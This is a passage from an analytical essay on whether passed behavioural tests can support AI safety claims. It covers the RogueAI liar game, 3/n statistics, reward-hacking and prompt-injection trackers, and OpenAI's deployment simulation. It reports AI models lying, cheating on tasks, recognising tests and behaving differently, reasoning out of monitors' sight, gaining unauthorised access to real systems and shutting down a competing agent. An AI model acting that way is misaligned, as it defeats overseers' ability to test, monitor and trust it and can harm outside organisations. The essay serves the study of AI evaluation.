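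### Looking for the liar

A judged test can also look for bad conduct directly. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), the judge knows that both witnesses are machines and must work out which one may be lying. The game presents a small mystery, such as who sent an offensive email from a festival's account. Two copies of the language model GPT-4.1 play the suspects. One must tell the truth, while the other is guilty and may lie at any point. The judge can ask each one up to four questions and then decides which to "shut off".

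Visitors to a science festival in Italy completed 415 games and identified the deceptive witness in 235 of them (56.6%). This is better than chance, but barely useful. A player who trusted the witness they judged honest and shut off the other would have trusted the liar in more than four games out of ten.

The liars' answers did contain clues. Liars answered with a question three times as often as truthful witnesses, and 30% of their answers included words such as "perhaps", compared with 17% of truthful witnesses' answers. A simple classifier trained on such features identified the liar 75.6% of the time. Always accusing the witness who had written fewer words would have been right in 60.8% of games, which is still more often than the players were. Players tended to concentrate on the content of the answers. Those who asked about specific facts did no better than the rest, and neither did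 those who accused a witness directly.

The classifier's advantage may not last. It learnt the habits of one model with one set of instructions, and a developer could tell the deceptive witness to stop asking questions back. The witness was also free to tell the truth, so in some games it may hardly have lied. It lied because somebody had given it permission, whereas a customer would want to know whether a system lies without permission.

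Even so, RogueAI is closer than the imitation game to the kind of test needed to support a safety claim, because it treats fooling the judges as bad behaviour, and deceit is something a safety claim could forbid. The players' poor results are also a warning against certifying a system as honest because people who talked to it found it honest.

### What a pass does support

GPT-4.5's 73% win rate supports only the claim that, with a suitable prompt, it can impersonate a person in a five-minute text conversation with students or online workers. This ability poses a risk. Ben Bergen, who co-wrote the study, told UC San Diego that many people would like to use bots to persuade others to hand over their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product.

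Several weaknesses that make passing an imitation test poor evidence of intelligence matter much less in assessing the risk of fraud. A fraudster can write the persona prompt that the machine needed, and many of the fraudster's targets will be credulous, as the judges were. The test may even understate the danger, because its judges know that one witness is a machine, while a person who receives a friendly message from a stranger usually has no such warning.

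A failed imitation test offers little reassurance that a machine can't pass as human, because the failure may only mean that nobody had yet found the right instructions. GPT-4.5 lost most of its games with the basic prompt but won most of them with the persona prompt.

A pass can therefore refute a safety claim, such as a company's assurance that its system could never pass for a human. But it can't show that the system tells the truth or gives safe advice, because a harmful system and a harmless one with the same conversational skills could pass equally often. If they did, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and, by the same reasoning as for intelligence, a pass shouldn't change our opinion of how the system behaves.

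Blind ratings of moral advice support a different narrow claim, that people like the raters find a model's advice on published dilemmas about as useful as a professional's. A newspaper could reasonably rely on such ratings when deciding whether to try an AI advice column. A hospital that wanted the same model to allocate intensive-care beds would need evidence of how the model allocates them.

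## Can passed tests support a claim that a system is safe?

Suppose a company claims that its pharmacy chatbot will recommend a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 conversation in 10,000. Testers can check this by talking to the chatbot as customers would and counting the dangerous recommendations, without judging whether it seems human.

Even if the claim is true, the system could still do a lot of harm. A chatbot that holds 3 million conversations a year could recommend a dangerous dose almost 300 times without making the claim false.

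### How many clean conversations are enough?

If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers who see no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The borderline rate satisfies

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

For small p, the left-hand side is close to e<sup>−np</sup>. Since e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, np must be about 3, which gives

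p ≈ 3 / n.

Three hundred conversations without a dangerous recommendation therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 such conversations.

Testers can still support a claim of safety after some failures if they run a longer test. They also need more conversations if judges overlook failures. If judges miss half of them, showing that the actual failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 means showing that the detected rate is below 1 in 20,000, which takes twice as many conversations.

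| Failures detected | Conversations needed | Conversations needed if judges miss half the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 126,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 | 210,000 |

Judges can also wrongly flag harmless conversations. If they do this for 1 in 1,000, they will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 conversations, and someone who knows about medicines has to check each one.

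A chatbot that satisfies the claim may still fail the test. If it recommends a dangerous dose in 1 conversation in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 conversations without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is only 74%. The company needs either a chatbot much safer than it claims or a much longer test.

A company can also get a clean run by trying repeatedly. Suppose that every version of its chatbot fails in 1 conversation in 10,000. Each version then has a 5% chance of completing a test of 30,000 conversations without a failure. If the company tests fourteen versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. Testers should therefore report every run.

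The 3/n bound applies only to the kinds of conversation the testers sampled. Suppose 1% of customers take a blood thinner, and the chatbot gives all its dangerous recommendations to them. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the rate for these customers is 1 in 100. If the testers never posed as someone taking a blood thinner, they could finish 30,000 conversations without seeing a dangerous recommendation.

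### Why a win rate hides rare failures

An imitation test is a very inefficient way to find rare failures. Imagine a machine that judges cannot tell from a person, except that in 1 conversation in 1,000 it does something so obviously wrong that any judge would identify it. Judges guess in the other 999 games, so their accuracy is

0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.5005,

or 50.05%, compared with 50% for a machine that never fails. By the formula for equivalence tests, a 95% confidence interval narrow enough to separate the two, with a margin of 0.0005, takes about 3.8 million games. Even then, the experiment would detect the difference only about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take about 7.8 million.

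Testers who simply looked for the failure would have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 conversations. At the rate in the pharmacy claim, they would need 30,000 conversations, compared with 384 million games.

The win rate is such a poor measure because it mixes a few informative verdicts with a huge number of guesses. A judge who had just received a lethal recommendation would probably mention it when giving reasons for the verdict, and an attentive researcher would notice. But the researcher would then be counting failures and would not need the win rate.

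### The limits of testing in engineering

Long before chatbots existed, safety engineers traditionally wanted software on which lives depend to have a failure probability between 10<sup>−7</sup> and 10<sup>−9</sup> for a mission of one to ten hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that a requirement of fewer than 10<sup>−9</sup> failures per hour for some safety-critical systems prompted them to examine whether anyone could show that software met it. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need over 340 years.

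The resulting paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), argues that such requirements are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of software, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

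A clean record is also weaker evidence about future conversations than one might expect. Someone who initially considers every failure rate equally likely, and then sees 30,000 clean conversations, should give only about a 50% chance that the next 30,000 will all be clean. The pharmacy chatbot handles 3 million conversations a year, and the chance that the next 3 million will all be clean is about 1%.

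Combining two safeguards might avoid the need for long tests. Suppose the chatbot drafts a dangerous recommendation in 1 conversation in 100, and a separate filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous recommendations. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, a dangerous recommendation reaches a customer in only 1 conversation in 10,000. Bounding each rate at 1% takes 300 trials without an error.

But the filter may miss exactly the mistakes the chatbot makes, especially if both learnt from the same text. To rule this out, the testers must see the filter catch 300 of the chatbot's real mistakes in a row. Since the chatbot makes one mistake per 100 conversations, collecting 300 takes 30,000 conversations, as many as testing the whole system would have taken.

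The pharmacy claim is modest compared with the requirements for aircraft software. A company can run 30,000 simulated conversations fairly quickly, though it needs people or programs that can recognise a dangerous dose in the transcripts. Testing can therefore support the claim if the conversations resemble those of real customers and the chatbot responds to testers as it would to customers.

### Counting a defined failure

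The AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker in December 2026 that counts several kinds of failure in AI agents. One of them is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really completing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports these rates across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
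| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These figures are far more relevant to safety than a win rate, because the testers decided what counted as a failure and then counted it. The differences are large enough to matter to anyone choosing a model. To base a safety claim on one of these figures, a company would still have to show how the scenarios relate to its own use. An average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats in 0.8% of attempts at every scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of attempts at one scenario and never in the other 24. If a customer's work resembles that one scenario, the average greatly understates how often the model would cheat. Running the same 25 scenarios more often would not fix this.

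Cheating rates for the same model can differ between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Claude Opus 5.5 a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is more than twice Gray Swan's figure. Mantas Mazeika, who helped create CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the tendency to cheat. A cheating rate therefore describes a model given particular instructions and tasks, and a safety claim has to specify all three.

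Failures can go undetected even when they are clearly defined. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a test or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It used a language model to flag violations in the records of each run. It then estimated how many violations this automated judge missed by checking it against cases of cheating that people had identified. Because the judge may have missed some, UK AISI treats its published cheating rates as lower bounds.

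*Every Frontier Model Cheated* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that all five models tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at some point. Each model took 475 tests. If no cheating had been detected in one of the models, the 3/n rule would only have put an upper bound of about 0.6% on its cheating rate, or about 0.8% if the automated judge missed a fifth of all cheating cases.

The 3/n rule assumes that conversations arrive more or less at random, so it can't bound the success rate of an attacker who searches for conversations that make the system fail. Gray Swan also measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A real attacker may try more than 15 times and can reuse whatever works.

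### Does good conduct in a test carry over to use?

Even a large and varied test can mislead if the model has test awareness, the ability to tell whether it is being tested or actually used. Such a model might behave well only when it detects a test, just as a dead wire connected to a fink becomes live only when somebody touches it. Testers would then see good behaviour every time, even though the model had no general disposition to behave well.

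A system's ability to recognise tests could greatly weaken the 3/n bound. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot recognises 99% of the test conversations as tests and never recommends a dangerous dose in those. Only the other 300 of the 30,000 conversations are evidence of how it will treat customers. If the chatbot makes no dangerous recommendation in those 300 either, the bound on its failure rate with customers is 1%, a hundred times the rate the company claims.

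A figure of 99% is realistic for some tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.2 whether records of conversations and tasks came from ordinary use or from a test. The model classified almost 100% of the examples from some traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use.

Newer models may be more aware that they are being tested. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's safety document, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it in its written reasoning, the text a model produces while working out its answer. If so, counting the cases in which a model writes that it is being tested will understate how often models recognise tests.

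A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it, just as a pharmacist who knows an inspector is watching may still give the usual advice. To find out whether awareness affects a model's conduct, researchers have to compare its failure rates in tests it recognises and in situations it takes to be real. The recognition rate alone gives only the worst case, in which the model behaved differently in every test it recognised.

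A model might also behave worse if it thinks its actions have no real effects. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet. If they believed what they were told, they may have mistaken real systems for practice targets. Their conduct would then be poor evidence of what they would do when they knew the systems were real.

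### Tests that resemble ordinary use

The obvious remedy is to make tests look like real use. OpenAI's method is to replay old conversations with a new model:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model and remove details that could identify the user.
2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete everything after it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
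4. Use another model to count the replies that contain any of a list of defined failures.
5. After release, count the same failures in real conversations and compare the two rates.

Replaying conversations greatly reduces the difference a model might notice. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to its 5.4% for real ones. If the pharmacy chatbot behaved well only in conversations it took for tests, a rate of about 5% would still leave about 28,500 of 30,000 conversations useful, so the loss would hardly matter.

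Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the forecasts on about 1.3 million conversations with four of OpenAI's models. They tracked 20 kinds of failure, such as producing forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate in real use. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, such a forecast is between about 7 and 15 in 100,000.

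Williams and colleagues made one of their largest errors in forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, and estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

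If a pharmacy conversation contains five replies on average, and a failed conversation contains one dangerous reply, the pharmacy claim allows 1 dangerous reply in 50,000. To allow for a 21-fold error, the company would need a forecast below about 1 in a million. But OpenAI says that its experiments cannot be expected to measure failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If the largest error were only 2.5-fold, a forecast below 1 in 125,000 would be enough, and the method could provide it. Better simulation might therefore let the company support a claim that it otherwise couldn't.

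The method also has to beat simpler ones. It correctly predicted whether a failure would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 comparisons where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts were right in 7. But for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming that each failure would be as common as with the previous model. That assumption works well when failure rates change little, but a company has less need for a forecast in that case than when they change a lot.

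Agents are harder to test this way because they use tools, such as web searches and file systems, whose responses change over time. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools, and a judge program tried to tell the simulated runs from real ones. The simulated runs' win rate was 11.6% at first and rose to 49.5% when the imitating model could consult material such as the project's files from the time of the original run. An imitation test makes sense here because testers want their simulation to be indistinguishable from real use.

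Outsiders don't have access to a company's private conversations. When OpenAI instead used 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An independent tester could therefore roughly check a company's forecasts, at least for common failures.

Old conversations can't include requests that people will make only once they have a more capable model. For example, users will start sending prescriptions to a chatbot when they know it can read them. OpenAI presents replaying old conversations as an addition to deliberate attempts to provoke failures, which are still necessary for rare but severe harms.

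### Watching the system in use

Real customers provide the right mixture of conversations without simulation. Suppose the pharmacy lets the chatbot draft answers for a tenth of its 3 million conversations a year, and a pharmacist checks each answer before the customer sees it. The pharmacy will collect 30,000 real cases in about five weeks, with little risk to anyone. The evidence will also come from the same use that the claim is about, although the chatbot might still detect that it was being tested.

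The company can keep monitoring for failures after the trial, but it will then be detecting harm that has already occurred or is about to. This may be acceptable for a rude reply, which someone can apologise for, but it is of little use for a message recommending a fatal dose, unless the monitor can stop the message in time.

Searches of the records can also miss things. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real systems, and found three. It had tried to select the transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, but the selection was incomplete, and a fourth case turned up in August among the transcripts left out. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used a simple scan to pick out 9.2 million, and had Claude review those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.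 It is much better evidence, though it depends on the scan picking out the right transcripts and on Claude recognising an incident when it reads about one.

Monitors of this kind often rely on a model's written reasoning. If a chatbot writes "this dose is too high, but the customer seems impatient", a monitor can catch the problem even when the reply looks harmless. Written reasoning may be becoming less useful as evidence. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

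### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers study the processes inside a model, so they could in principle provide evidence that doesn't depend on what it says or does. Block's psychologism makes such evidence relevant to intelligence, and it may also be relevant to safety. One chatbot might avoid dangerous doses because it has worked out what is safe, and another because it has detected a test, yet both could give identical answers throughout the test. If researchers could tell the two processes apart, they would know which chatbot to trust with customers.

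They could also use such evidence to correct the 3/n calculation. If they could reliably detect when a model was treating a conversation as a test, they could discard those conversations and apply the calculation to the rest.

Interpretability tools are not yet good enough to support a safety claim. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that the team had shifted its focus from fully explaining models, which has proved difficult, to work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text has been more successful, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on this method. But the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) described a similar move at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving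 specific problems.

A monitor can be useful even if it isn't reliable enough to use alone. If it catches 60% of the dangerous recommendations that the pharmacy's other checks miss, it more than halves the number that reach customers. But the company still can't infer that a particular recommendation is safe just because the monitor didn't flag it.

### An outside review of a safety argument

Developers do not usually base a broad safety claim on a single test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that its models will cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by acting against what people intend. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that it would probably have noticed severe, pervasive misalignment. It lists as a limitation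 that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Anthropic rated the overall risk as low, up from "very low" in February, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. ITmedia attributes the change to how the models behaved in tests designed to provoke bad conduct. In one experiment, Claude Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its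 methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after receiving Anthropic's comments and kept their conclusions.

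An argument from limited capabilities avoids some difficulties of testing conduct. If a model can't carry out a complicated fraud, it doesn't matter whether it would try. But testers have to know that the model was not holding back, and they have to make the argument again for each more capable model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later and based on much greater access, considers the danger that AI will speed up its own development. It agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

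### Is there anything better than behaviour?

A defender of behavioural testing can accept all these difficulties and ask what the alternative is. Regulators approve medicines based largely on how patients respond to them, sometimes before anyone fully understands how the medicines work. Evidence about a model's internals also depends on behaviour. Before researchers can trust a deception detector, they have to test it on known cases of the model deceiving someone, which they usually find by comparing what the model said with what it did.

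This is a good reply, and OpenAI's results support it. Across 60 comparisons covering three models, the forecast failure rates correlated with the real ones at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A model's conduct in a large, ordinary sample of conversations therefore predicted its later conduct well, even though nobody had explained how the model worked. The forecasts came from counting specific failures in realistic conversations, which is very different from asking whether a machine seems human or trustworthy.

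The reply is convincing for failures that are common enough to count in tests and for uses that change slowly. It does not help much with a harm that might occur once in a billion conversations, or with a model that acts differently only in circumstances nobody has sampled. In these cases, a company may do better to limit what the system can do. The pharmacy could have ordinary software block any dose outside the range its pharmacists have approved for that medicine and patient. It would then need to check the approved ranges and the software enforcing them, a much smaller job than testing everything the chatbot might say.
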